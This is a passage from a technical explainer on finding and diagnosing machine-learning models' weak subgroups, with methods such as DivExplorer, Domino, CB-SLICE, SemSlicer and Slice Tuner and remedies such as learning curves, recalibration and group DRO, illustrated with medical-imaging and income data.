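| 90% and 10% | 83.3% | 5.1% |

In the last row, the plain comparison put one group's error rate only 8% above the other's on average. With 5,000 utterances per group, that difference was usually statistically significant, and more data would have made false findings even more common. The regression did well because it included the right factor. In a real audit, the team may not know which factor matters or may not have recorded it.

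*Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, 2026) added the content of each sentence to the regression, as a list of numbers computed by the model under test. In a simulation, male voices asked mostly easy questions and female voices mostly hard ones. The answers scored 12.4% higher for male voices, although only difficulty affected the scores. With content in the regression, the difference shrank to 0.3% or less.

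The results on real recordings from the LibriSpeech benchmark are less clear. On the easier test set, with 40 speakers, the word error rate was 28% lower for men than for women. After the regression adjusted for content and for differences between individual speakers, it was still 18% to 20% lower, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Liu attributes the original gap largely to speakers and content, but about two thirds of it remained, and 40 speakers are too few to rule out a gap that size. The explanation fits the harder set better. The error rate there was 16% higher for men, and the adjustment reduced the difference to 2%.

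Confounding can also hide a real weakness. Herlihy and colleagues test whether adding variables to a regression improves its fit. To check the method, they kept the data on their hospital patients but replaced the model's predictions with artificial ones that depended on known variables. In one version, the predictions depended on both age and race, but age appeared to make no difference when tested alone (p = 0.66). Its effect became clear only when the regression also included race (p < 0.001). In another version, where the predictions depended only on the number of diagnoses, the tests wrongly indicated a combined effect of age and race.

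For the actual readmission model, adding race, age and gender to a regression that already included clinical variables improved the fit for accuracy and the false positive rate, so the clinical variables did not fully explain the differences between groups. The researchers did not interpret the individual coefficients of their penalized regression because they found them too unstable. They also point out that a harmless-looking explanation doesn't reduce the harm. If poor audio explains why one group gets worse transcripts, the group is still harmed, but the team now knows to work on noise.

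A regression finds only the kinds of effect the analyst includes. In the artificial data where the classifier fails when a = b = c, none of the three variables has an effect on its own, so a regression without interaction terms would find nothing. Adding a term for each pair of variables would be enough to describe the weak group exactly.

### Dropping conditions that add little

A search through combinations creates another kind of overlap, because a weak slice usually reappears with extra conditions. DivExplorer can prune these repeats by dropping any combination in which a condition changes the gap by less than a set threshold. In the two-variable example, "A and B" has an error rate of 30%, the same as A alone, so DivExplorer would drop the combination.

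In borderline cases, the choice of threshold determines whether a slice is kept. FreaAI found an error rate of 20.3% for people aged 33 to 64 and 25.1% for those in that age range who work 41 to 99 hours a week. The hours condition adds 4.8 points, so a five-point threshold would remove the narrower slice. A four-point threshold would keep it if removing the age condition also changed the rate by more than four points.

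This rule keeps B itself, because the only shorter version of the slice "B" is the whole dataset, and B's error rate is 12 points above the overall rate. The rule can also keep two slices that contain mostly the same people but are defined by different attributes. After Pastor and colleagues pruned their *Adult* results with a five-point threshold, the top two slices were married professionals (7% of the records) and professionals who are husbands (6%).

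The analyst can catch such repeats by comparing the records themselves, dividing the number of records in both slices by the number in at least one of them. For A and B, this gives 160 / 240 = 67%, and for married people and husbands it is probably about 89%. When the overlap is high, the analyst can remove one slice's records and recalculate the other's error rate. B has 4 errors in the 40 records it doesn't share with A, which is no worse than the remaining records, while A still has 12 errors in the 40 it doesn't share with B.

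### Dividing the gap among conditions

DivExplorer can also estimate how much each condition contributes to a slice's gap. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. The program adds the conditions one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the gap.

For "A and B", the overall error rate is 14%. The gap is 16 points for A, 12 points for B and 16 points for both together.

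| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 16 | 0 |
| B first, then A | 4 | 12 |
| Average | 10 | 6 |

As a formula, the credit for A is

credit(A) = ½ × gap(A) + ½ × [gap(A and B) − gap(B)]

For a slice with k conditions, adding a condition to j others has a weight of j! × (k − j − 1)! / k!. When k is 2, the weight is ½ whether j is 0 or 1.

The credits always add up to the slice's gap, but they don't remove confounding. B gets 6 of the 16 points although it has no effect on the errors. All 6 come from the order that starts with B, because that order credits B with its misleading 12-point gap from the one-variable table. The two-way table is more reliable here.

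The method has a related fault when two conditions always occur together. If B held for exactly the same 200 records as A, whichever condition came first would add 16 points and the other would add nothing, so each would get 8 points, half of what it gets alone. With a third identical condition, each would get about 5. A serious weakness could therefore look minor because several conditions in the data describe it. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge the halving and suggest looking at the shorter slices too. Pruning also helps because it removes the combined slice.

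They also calculate a global version, which averages what a condition adds across all the slices it can join. On the a = b = c data, the global version correctly identifies a, b and c, which look harmless individually. In *Adult*, having a master's degree has the largest gap in false positive rate of any single condition, but its global value is much lower because it adds less in combination with other conditions.

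### Conditions that bring a slice back towards the average

Pastor and colleagues call a condition corrective if adding it to a segment reduces the gap between the segment's rate and the overall rate. In the COMPAS reoffending data, the false positive rate is 8.8% overall and 15.0% for African-American men, a gap of 6.2 percentage points. Adding "no prior offences" lowers the segment's rate to 9.7% and the gap to 0.9 points. African-American men with prior offences must therefore have a rate above 15.0%, and the analyst should look for the source of the gap in that group.

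The word "corrective" can mislead, because it means only that a condition moves a group's rate closer to the overall rate. Defendants with no prior offences who spent less than a week in jail have a false positive rate of about 4.4%, well below the overall 8.8%. For African-American defendants in that group, the rate is about 8.5%, so DivExplorer lists being African-American as a corrective condition. But these defendants are wrongly labelled as likely reoffenders about twice as often as the group as a whole.

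The same caution applies to African-American men with no prior offences. Their rate of 9.7% is close to the overall rate, but the overall rate includes people with long records, so a fairer comparison would be with other defendants who have no prior offences.

### How the counterpart changes the gap

Slice Finder compares a slice with all the other records, DivExplorer with the whole dataset, and meval with the records that differ from the slice on every variable that defines it. The next table shows these comparisons, and two narrower ones, for the original example's "A and B" slice, which has a 30% error rate.

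| Compared with | Records | Error rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other records | 840 | 11% | 19 |
| The whole dataset | 1,000 | 14% | 16 |
| Neither A nor B | 760 | 10% | 20 |
| A without B | 40 | 30% | 0 |
| B without A | 40 | 10% | 20 |

Comparing a slice with the whole dataset makes its gap smaller, because the slice is part of the dataset:

gap from the whole dataset = (1 − slice's share of the records) × gap from all other records

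Comparing a slice with the whole dataset understates how much it differs from the other records, because the dataset includes the slice itself. The effect is small for a slice with 1% of the records but substantial for a large one. In the income example, men make up two thirds of the people, and their log loss is 0.19 higher than women's but only 0.06 higher than the overall loss. Ranking slices by their gap from the whole dataset therefore favours small slices.

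Comparing a slice with all other records has a different drawback, because those records may include another weak slice. The comparison group for wives includes 12,463 husbands, on whom the model also does badly, so the effect size of 0.46 for wives probably understates how much worse the model does on wives than on unmarried people.

Meval's comparison avoids both problems in this example, since neither A nor B holds for any of the 760 records. Sutariya and Petersen chose it partly to avoid comparing a group with a larger one that contains it, such as young women with all women. But the 20-point gap could come from A, from B or from both, and the researchers leave methods for separating the variables to future work. The comparison group also shrinks quickly as conditions are added. With three independent yes-or-no variables that each split the data in half, it contains only an eighth of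 the records.

The last two rows of the table change one condition at a time, so they show which condition matters. A practical approach is to compare each slice with all other records when searching for weak slices, then change one condition at a time to explain them. The report should state the comparison group next to every gap.

### Why attribution does not show a cause

None of these methods can show that a variable causes the errors, because they only divide the errors among the variables the analyst supplies, and A may be a proxy for something nobody recorded. In the telephone example, the model did badly on customers in months 11 to 15, and a two-way table might have ruled out age or region. But the likely reason was the end of an introductory discount, which was not among the variables. A careful analyst would report that errors are concentrated in those months, without claiming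 that length of membership causes them.

The result also depends on which variables the analyst holds fixed. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, whether the same comparison removed a gap depended on how the data arose. Holding the predictor variables fixed generally removed the gap only when the same predictor values led to the same outcomes in every group, or when the groups barely overlapped. The analyst therefore needs knowledge of the subject to choose which variables to hold fixed.

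Controlling for too many variables can hide a real problem. Suppose police arrest one group more often than another for the same conduct. That group would then have more recorded offences, and a model that relies on those records could wrongly flag more of its members. A regression that controls for prior offences might show no remaining difference between the groups, even though the difference arose through those records.

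## Weak groups that no recorded variable describes

A segment table can show only groups that the data's columns describe. A weak group that no recorded variable identifies is called a hidden slice. In the telephone example, months 11 to 15 stood out because the discount ended at about the same time for every customer. If each customer's discount had ended at a random time, the extra errors would have spread across all the months, and no row would have stood out.

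### A collapsed lung without a chest drain

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a tube called a chest drain, so an X-ray that shows a drain usually comes from a patient already in treatment. The dataset did not record whether an X-ray showed a drain. A radiologist reviewing the classifier's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, and then labelled the test images for drains.

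The classifier's AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly described patients whose doctors had already found and treated the problem. The classifier did worse on untreated patients, who are in the most danger.

A hidden slice can also cause a gap between recorded groups. Earlier studies found that classifiers that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays perform differently on men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, traced much of this gap to chest drains. In one dataset, drains appeared in 23.0% of the men without a collapsed lung and 14.7% of the women without one. The classifier gave higher scores to X-rays with drains, which would produce more false alarms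 among men. When the researchers made drains equally common in both sexes in the test set, the difference in AUROC was no longer significant. An analyst who had data on sex but not on drains would have found a real gap and probably looked for an anatomical cause.

Reading through errors worked here because the radiologist recognized the pattern. Another option is to list the important subtypes in advance and label them all, but this finds only the groups that someone thought to list.

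### Finding groups from embeddings

Automatic methods look for hidden slices in embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes for each record. Similar records usually get similar numbers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the collapsed-lung images by the classifier's own embeddings and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one. The same method barely separated the weak group in a set of bone X-rays. That model did badly on degenerative joint disease, which made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one.

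*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) changed both the embeddings and the clustering. It takes the records, their true labels and the model's predictions as input. It computes the embeddings with a separate network such as CLIP, which was trained on pairs of images and captions to give matching images and captions similar embeddings.

Domino then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several clusters. In each cluster, the embeddings follow a normal distribution, and each label and each prediction has its own probability. The method chooses the clusters that maximize

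sum over records of log [sum over clusters of P(cluster) × P(embedding | cluster) × P(label | cluster)^γ × P(prediction | cluster)^γ]

where P(label | cluster) is the probability of the record's label in that cluster, and likewise for the other terms. With γ at zero, only the embeddings matter, so the clusters contain records that look alike. A larger γ favours clusters whose records share the same kind of mistake, such as missed collapsed lungs.

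Finally, Domino describes each cluster with a phrase. It averages the cluster's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the cluster's most common class, which leaves what distinguishes these records from others of that class. It then searches a list of thousands of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches this difference.

To test Domino, the researchers built 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The slices were rare in the training data, had unreliable labels, or broke a correlation that the model could exploit. Domino found the weak slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first as a description of the slice was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

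Domino therefore missed nearly two thirds of the weak slices the researchers knew about. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such a tool could give its users a false sense of security.

The result also depends on the embedding. On photographs, CLIP's embeddings did nearly 15 points better than those of the classifier being tested, though the gap was much smaller when the weakness came from a correlation the classifier had learned. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages deep networks to ignore irrelevant variation. If an embedding has discarded a difference between scanners, for example, clustering that embedding cannot recover it.

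### Clustering only the errors

Domino takes its descriptions from a separate network, so a description may have little to do with why the model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts that people can name, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone.

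CB-SLICE takes the records that the model got wrong and clusters them by the model's scores for the concepts that most affect its predictions. It describes each cluster by the concepts that do most to place records in it. In the bird photographs introduced earlier, one cluster contained landbirds that the model wrongly judged to be medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds. This explains the mistake better than the background does, since the model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water.

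The researchers compared CB-SLICE with Domino on four datasets with known weak groups. The next table shows averages over five runs with concept bottleneck models that learned both steps together. "Top 10" is the share of a slice's ten most typical records that belong to the known group, and "whole slice" is the share of all its records that do.

| Dataset and weak groups | Domino, top 10 | CB-SLICE, top 10 | Domino, whole slice | CB-SLICE, whole slice |
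|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on the "wrong" background | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Blond men, women with heavy make-up | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Two unusual pairs of handwritten digits | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

CB-SLICE scored higher throughout, although the top-10 difference for cats and dogs is within the variation between runs. Part of its advantage comes from clustering only the errors. Weak groups make up a larger share of the errors than of all records, so even a random sample of errors would tend to contain more records from these groups than a random sample of the same size from all records.

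A cluster of errors also has no error rate. To calculate one, the analyst must find the records that fit the same description but that the model got right. CB-SLICE needs labels for the concepts and can describe a failure only in terms of those concepts. If nobody included "chest drain" in the list, CB-SLICE cannot link errors to chest drains, and neither can the segment table.

### Hidden groups in 22,281 chest X-rays

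In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested subgroup discovery on 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually rich records of the patient, other illnesses and how the image was taken. Using these data, they trained a classifier to detect enlarged hearts. They then used one part of the data to fit a simplified version of Domino, which uses the classifier's predictions but not the true labels. This produced 15 groups, and they measured the classifier's performance on them in a separate test set of 22,281 images.

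| | Recorded groups | Discovered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 to 0.94 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| Share with an enlarged heart | 10% to 24% | 8% to 61% |
| Share of enlarged hearts found | 39% to 60% | 10% to 98% |

Differing base rates could account for most of the wider spread in accuracy. Over the whole test set, the classifier detected 47% of the enlarged hearts and correctly labeled 94% of the other images negative. If both rates had been the same in every discovered group, accuracy would still have ranged from about 0.65 in the group where 61% of patients had an enlarged heart to 0.90 in the group where 8% did.

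Bissoto and colleagues argue that base rates can't be the whole explanation, because measures that don't depend on them also varied. In 7 of the 15 groups, the share of enlarged hearts that the classifier found differed significantly from its share in the rest of the data. But the groups were formed partly from the classifier's predictions, and a group made up mostly of positive predictions will contain few missed cases and many false alarms, whatever its patients have in common.

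The researchers found no recorded characteristic that explained the weakest group, which had an accuracy of 0.61. The classifier answered "enlarged" for nearly everyone in it, so its accuracy there is the share of positive predictions that were right. The published figures imply that this share was also roughly 60% over the whole test set. The group was the only one with a significant difference in AUROC, at 0.67, but selecting images with similar scores also tends to lower AUROC. Without this group, accuracy in the discovered groups ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, hardly wider than the range for the recorded groups.

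The second-weakest group was more informative. The researchers repeatedly saw pacemakers in its images. Only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers. Several other groups remained partly or wholly unexplained. The groups also changed with the embedding. With a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images, four of the 15 groups were associated with lung disease, compared with none before. The discovered groups are therefore one of many possible ways to divide the data, and a second embedding may reveal weaknesses that the first one missed.

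### Do discovered groups lead people to correct conclusions?

Someone still has to look at a cluster and say what its records share. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how well people do this. Their 15 participants were computer science students who knew some machine learning. The model detected objects in photographs, and the study covered five kinds of object, including trains and broccoli.

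Each participant saw 12 sets of up to 20 photographs. Four sets came from Domino, four from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and four were random samples of the model's errors. For each set, the participant described a group of photographs on which the model seemed to do badly. The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted the description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

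| Photographs shown | Correct statements |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Domino helped, but about a quarter of the statements it prompted were wrong. Its advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers used CLIP to find the matching photographs and Domino's clusters also come from CLIP embeddings.

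How well a description fitted the photographs did not help participants tell whether a statement was correct. Of the statements based on Domino or PlaneSpot, 61% were correct overall, and 60% were correct when the description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods tend to select records with errors, so they may show a group's failures and leave out its successes. For example, "trains in snow" would be a good description of a cluster of 15 such photographs that the model got wrong, even if the model had recognized the trains in hundreds of others.

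Participants also disagreed about how to describe the sets. Three participants described each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the sets, they gave three different descriptions.

### Naming the group first

An analyst can correct for a misleading sample by collecting every record in the group. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this called SemSlicer. The user names a group, such as comments about Muslims, and a language model answers yes or no to whether each record in the dataset belongs to it. This can find comments that a keyword search would miss, such as one that mentions only Saudi Arabia or a mosque. The answers form a new column, which the analyst can use to calculate the group's error rate from both failures and successes.

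Yang and colleagues cite the user study's finding that discovered slices can mislead, and treat discovery as a source of ideas to check with SemSlicer. They tested the tool on four text datasets with 26 groups whose members they already knew. The best fully automatic version had an average F1 of 72%. It identified all seven groups on which the tested models did significantly worse than average, and wrongly flagged one other. Labelling 6,000 comments for one group cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human annotators.

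The labels were much less reliable for some small groups. Comments about men made up 2.5% of one dataset, and F1 for that group was only 30%, though some of the apparent mistakes may have been errors in the human labels. When records are wrongly labelled as members of a group, the difference between its error rate and that of the rest of the data usually looks smaller. Suppose the true error rate is 30% in the group and 10% elsewhere. If only 60% of the records labelled as members belong, and the others are typical of the rest of the data, the measured rate is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 10% = 22%. An analyst should therefore check a sample of the new labels by hand before concluding that a group is sound.

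SemSlicer can't suggest a group that nobody has thought of. Discovery can, which is why the two work best in sequence.

### When to add a column

A new column is worth adding when someone can state a rule that another person could apply without seeing the model's predictions. "The X-ray shows a chest drain" is such a rule, but "the image looks difficult" is not. Some columns need no labelling. For example, the telephone company could take the end date of each discount from its billing system and use it in the audit, even if the model never receives it.

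When labelling takes a lot of work, a small sample can show whether a suspected variable is worth labelling across the whole dataset. Olesen and colleagues suspected that a classifier for another lung condition relied on the cables of heart monitors. They labelled 100 images from the best cluster and 100 from the worst, separately for patients with and without the condition. Among patients without it, cables appeared in 95% of the images sampled from the worst cluster and 10% of those from the best. Such a contrast justifies recording cables as a variable, but it doesn't give the error rate for images with cables, because both samples come from extreme clusters.

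The next step is to label the whole evaluation set, or a random sample of it, including the records the model got right. For images, *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to predict missing columns, such as image quality or the patient's age group, with the predictions adjusted on a small set of images whose true values are known. The analyst then reruns the segment table with the new column and compares that column with the existing variables in two-way tables. If the data had recorded drains, such a table could have shown that much of the gap between men and women came from treatment. The confirmation set needs the new column too, because the idea came from errors in the evaluation set.

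If nobody can say what a cluster's records share, the cluster number can serve as a temporary column. The fitted mixture model can assign new records to the same clusters, so the team can measure the error rate on fresh data and send similar cases to a person for review. Clusters formed from the embeddings alone work better for this purpose. Otherwise the new column partly repeats the model's predictions, and the table may show a weak segment that is just the set of the model's positive predictions.

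## Deciding whether retraining will help

If the model does badly on a slice again in the confirmation set, the weakness is almost certainly real, but retraining won't necessarily fix it. The training data may contain too few such records, the labels may be wrong, or the recorded variables may not contain enough information to predict the outcome. More data of the same kind helps mainly in the first case. The table lists six common causes, with a check and a first remedy for each.

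| Possible cause | Check | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training records | Train on growing amounts of data and see whether the slice's error is still falling | Collect more records from the slice |
| Wrong labels | Relabel random samples from the slice and its counterpart | Correct the labels, then retrain |
| Missing predictor | Ask someone who knows the subject what the model can't see, and record it for a sample | Add the variable |
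| Model too simple for the slice | Try a more flexible model and see whether the slice's error falls | Keep the flexible model or add a term for the slice |
| Outcomes that are hard to predict | See whether very different models all stop at about the same error | Change the threshold or leave these cases to people |
| Changed population | Compare the slice's training records with its newest records | Retrain on recent records |

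To check whether the new records differ from the old ones, the analyst can train a classifier to tell them apart. If it does no better than guessing, the two sets look alike. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, use a score from this kind of classifier to compare hospitals. They include the label among the variables, so the classifier can also detect differences in how outcomes depend on the predictors.

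A performance gap can have several causes at once. *KAISEN* (2026) describes an audit of clinical risk models with a rule that attributes a gap either to label errors or to the model. In 48 runs where both were present, the rule attributed the gap to the model 21 times and to the labels 27 times. The rule also depends on examining the right columns. When the researchers applied it to unrelated columns in 48 runs where the model caused the gap, it never identified the model as the cause. It's safer to run every practical check and accept that there may be more than one cause.

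Wrong training labels in a slice do the most harm when the model can tell that slice from the rest of the data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) relabelled a random 25% of one group's positive training images as negative, then tested the models on correct labels. Accuracy didn't fall significantly when the groups were hard to tell apart in the images, probably because the models learned the right pattern from the other group. The easier it was to tell the groups apart, the more accuracy the mislabelled group lost.

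### Training error and test error

The model's error on the slice's training records narrows the list of causes. When a slice has high training error, Ackerman and colleagues suggest collecting more data if its support is low and writing separate logic for it if its support is high. They don't discuss slices with low training error, so the bottom row of this table extends their idea.

| | Few training records in the slice | Many training records in the slice |
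|---|---|---|
| High error in training and testing | The model has largely ignored the slice. Collect more records or give them more weight. | The model is too simple, a predictor is missing, labels are wrong or outcomes are hard to predict. More of the same data is unlikely to help. |
| Low error in training, high error in testing | The model has memorized the few records it saw. Collect more or simplify the model. | The population may have changed, or the model may be memorizing despite the large sample. Check dates and sources first. |

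The waterbird network described earlier belongs in the bottom left cell. It correctly classified all 56 training photographs of waterbirds on land but did badly on new ones. Large neural networks and random forests can fit almost any training set, even one with wrong labels, so their low training error is weak evidence that the labels are right.

The evidence for the top row is thin too. Ackerman and colleagues illustrate it with two slices, one of 12 training records and one of 172. The model makes two errors on the larger slice, for an accuracy of 98.8%.

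### Bias, variance and noise

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, give several of these causes a mathematical form. Imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same size. The answer that most of these models give for a record is the main prediction. The best possible prediction is the one that would be wrong least often, given only the recorded variables. A group's expected error then has three parts:

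expected error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction. Bias is the error that arises when the main prediction differs from the best one, and variance is the error that arises when individual models differ from the main prediction. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance.

Suppose a group of patients have identical recorded values and 20% of them fall ill. The best prediction for all of them is "healthy", which is wrong 20% of the time. If 90% of the trained models answer "healthy" and 10% answer "ill", the average error is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 26%. More training records could remove the extra six points by making the models agree. Only a new variable that separates the patients could bring the error below 20%. (For squared error, the three parts simply add up. For right-or-wrong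 errors, noise and variance carry weights, because a departure from the main prediction can turn a wrong answer into a right one.)

More training records can reduce a difference in variance between groups, a more flexible model can reduce a difference in bias, and new predictors can reduce a difference in noise. Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected error on both unless it gets new information or predicts worse than the best possible model.

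Variance is the easiest part to measure. The analyst retrains the model on resampled training sets and counts how often the predictions for the slice change. Bias and noise are much harder to measure because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) explains, both depend on the best possible classifier, which nobody knows. Chen and colleagues estimated noise in the *Adult* income data in three ways. For men, one method gave no more than 4% and another gave between 10% and 19%, so at least one is wrong. All three gave higher figures for men than for women, which fits the earlier finding that women's incomes are easier to classify in these data.

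### What a learning curve predicts

A learning curve shows how error falls as training data grow. Chen and colleagues use the form

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training records, α and β set the height and steepness of the curve, and δ is the floor that remains with unlimited data. The floor contains the noise and any bias that more data won't remove.

Suppose a slice has 1,600 training records. The analyst trains models with 100, 400 and all 1,600 of them, keeping the other training records the same, and measures the slice's error on the evaluation set each time. The results are 30%, 20% and 15%. Quadrupling the data first cut the error by 10 points and then by 5, so each quadrupling halves the improvement. The next steps would bring 2.5 points, then 1.25, and so on, for a total of 5 more points. The floor is therefore 10%, and the curve is

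error = 2 / √n + 0.10

| Training records in the slice | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| 1,600 (now) | 15% |
| 6,400 | 12.5% |
| 25,600 | 11.25% |
| Unlimited | 10% |

If the model's error is 15% on the slice and 8% on all other records, collecting more data could close at most five points of that seven-point gap. The first 4,800 new records would close 2.5 points, and the next 19,200 would close only another 1.25.

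Small measurement errors can change the estimated floor considerably. If the last result had been 16% instead of 15%, the same calculation would give a floor of 13.3%. If it had been 14%, the floor would be 5%, and the analyst might conclude that more data could close the whole gap. Measurement errors of this size are likely, because with 500 evaluation records in the slice, the standard error of a 15% error rate is 1.6 points. The analyst can repeat each training run on several random subsets, average the results, and use the curve to predict the error rate after the next one or two doublings of the data rather than to estimate the floor.

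In Chen and colleagues' income example, the gap in false negative rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 records. The gap was about 6 points on the full dataset, and extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives about 4 points. The gap in false positive rates was about 8 points in both cases. More data of the same kind would therefore narrow the false negative gap but not the false positive gap.

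### Slice Tuner: how much to collect for each slice

A team with several weak slices and a limited budget has to divide its spending. Tae and Whang (2020), in *Slice Tuner*, fit a learning curve to every slice and choose the number of new records for each, dᵢ, that minimizes

sum of bᵢ(sᵢ + dᵢ)^(−aᵢ) + λ × sum of max{0, bᵢ(sᵢ + dᵢ)^(−aᵢ) / A − 1}

Here sᵢ is the number of training records the slice already has, aᵢ and bᵢ describe its curve, and A is the current average loss. The first sum is the total predicted loss. The second penalizes slices whose predicted loss would still be above A, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The total cost of the new records must equal the budget, and the cost per record can differ between slices. When the researchers paid people online to find photographs of faces, a picture of an Indian woman took about 50% longer to find than one of a Black man.

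New records for one slice also change the model's results on others, so the best version of the method buys records in stages. Suppose two slices have 10 records each, and the formula recommends 10 more for one and 40 more for the other, which would make one slice 2.5 times the size of the other. The program limits how much this ratio can change at each stage, so it buys only 5 and 20 records, retrains the model, fits new curves and recalculates.

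The next table compares this method with adding the same number of records to every slice. The gap is the average difference between a slice's loss and the overall loss. Each test added 3,000 records, except the income test, which added 300.

| Data | Loss before | Loss, equal amounts | Loss, Slice Tuner | Gap before | Gap, equal amounts | Gap, Slice Tuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of clothing | 0.472 | 0.355 | 0.341 | 0.283 | 0.230 | 0.173 |
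| Photographs of faces | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.547 | 0.091 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| *Adult* income data | 0.263 | 0.257 | 0.253 | 0.103 | 0.099 | 0.094 |

On the clothing photographs, most of the reduction in loss came from having more data, while the choice of slices did more to reduce the gap. On the income data, more than 90% of the gap remained. The slices there were combinations of race and sex. Incomes are easier to predict for some of these groups than for others, and adding records doesn't change that.

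The method requires slices that don't overlap, so a team would first have to divide its weak slices into separate groups. It also uses curves without a floor. In the worked example above, such a curve through the last two points would predict an error of 8.4% at 25,600 records instead of 11.25%, so the program could keep buying data for a slice that has little left to gain. Refitting the curves after each purchase reduces this risk. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) instead calculates which small change in the mix of training data would most improve the worst group, but the result holds only until a different group becomes the worst.

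### When more records from the slice do not help

Two recent studies show that a slice's size and error rate are poor guides to whether it needs more data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) retrained image and text models on training sets of fixed size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether it had seen only older patients or none. A skin-lesion model, by contrast, was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its training set had no images from that source.

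The gain correlated with how far apart the two groups lay in the model's internal representation. Groups that were rare in the original training data, or that the model initially did badly on, did not consistently gain. If the model represents two groups in nearly the same way, it can learn about one from the other. A team can test for this before collecting new data by retraining without the slice's existing records. If the slice's error hardly changes, more records like those probably won't help.

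Tan and colleagues studied the more common case, in which the extra data come from a different source. For each of 12 hospitals, they trained models on 1,000 of its intensive-care patients, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital. At one hospital, adding data from any of the others improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but almost always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Neither a group's share of the new data, its number of records, nor its similarity to the target patients reliably predicted the gain. Each test set had only 400 patients, so some of the changes in the smaller groups may be noise.

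Accuracy was lower for groups where the model predicted the outcome too often or too rarely. This is partly automatic, because the difference between the predicted and actual share of positives can't exceed the error rate. It still suggests trying recalibration, which takes little compute and adjusts the model's scores after training to match the observed frequencies. The researchers found that adding data worked best together with recalibration.

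### New predictors, thresholds and withheld predictions

If similar records in the slice have different outcomes, the team should look for a variable that separates them. Chen and colleagues found that their income model missed 41% of high-earning women in executive and managerial jobs, but 16% of high-earning men in those jobs. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. They suggest that women listed as managers hold a wider range of jobs than the data can distinguish, and that finer job categories might help. In the telephone example, the useful variable would be the end date of each discount. The team can collect the variable for a small sample first to see whether it is worth collecting for everyone.

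If the model ranks the slice's records well but flags too many or too few of them, changing the threshold is enough and no retraining is needed. The team should choose the threshold on one set of records and measure the result on another. In some fields, the law restricts using different thresholds for different groups of people.

A rule or a second model could handle the slice separately. A second model has fewer records to learn from, and in Chen and colleagues' early tests, fitting one model for each group raised the error for both groups. A compromise is to keep one model and add a variable that marks the slice.

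The team can also withhold predictions for the slice. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a company that delays its self-driving software in snowy areas because the software misses stop signs there. If a slice has 5% of the cases and a 30% error rate, sending it to staff means they decide one case in 20. This is worthwhile only if they are wrong on less than 30% of those cases, which the team should measure. Staff with no more information than the model may do no better.

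### Training for the worst group

Other remedies change how training treats the existing records. Reweighting makes each record from the slice count more, much like adding copies of it to the data. This adds no information, and Tan and colleagues warn that copying records can lead a model to overfit them. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues developed in their waterbird study, keeps raising the weight of whichever group has the highest loss. DFR takes less computation because it keeps most of a trained neural network and refits only the last layer, using data with equal numbers of records from each group.

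These methods can work very well when the model relies on a misleading cue, or shortcut. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) compares them on image datasets with a known shortcut. The table shows accuracy in the worst group.

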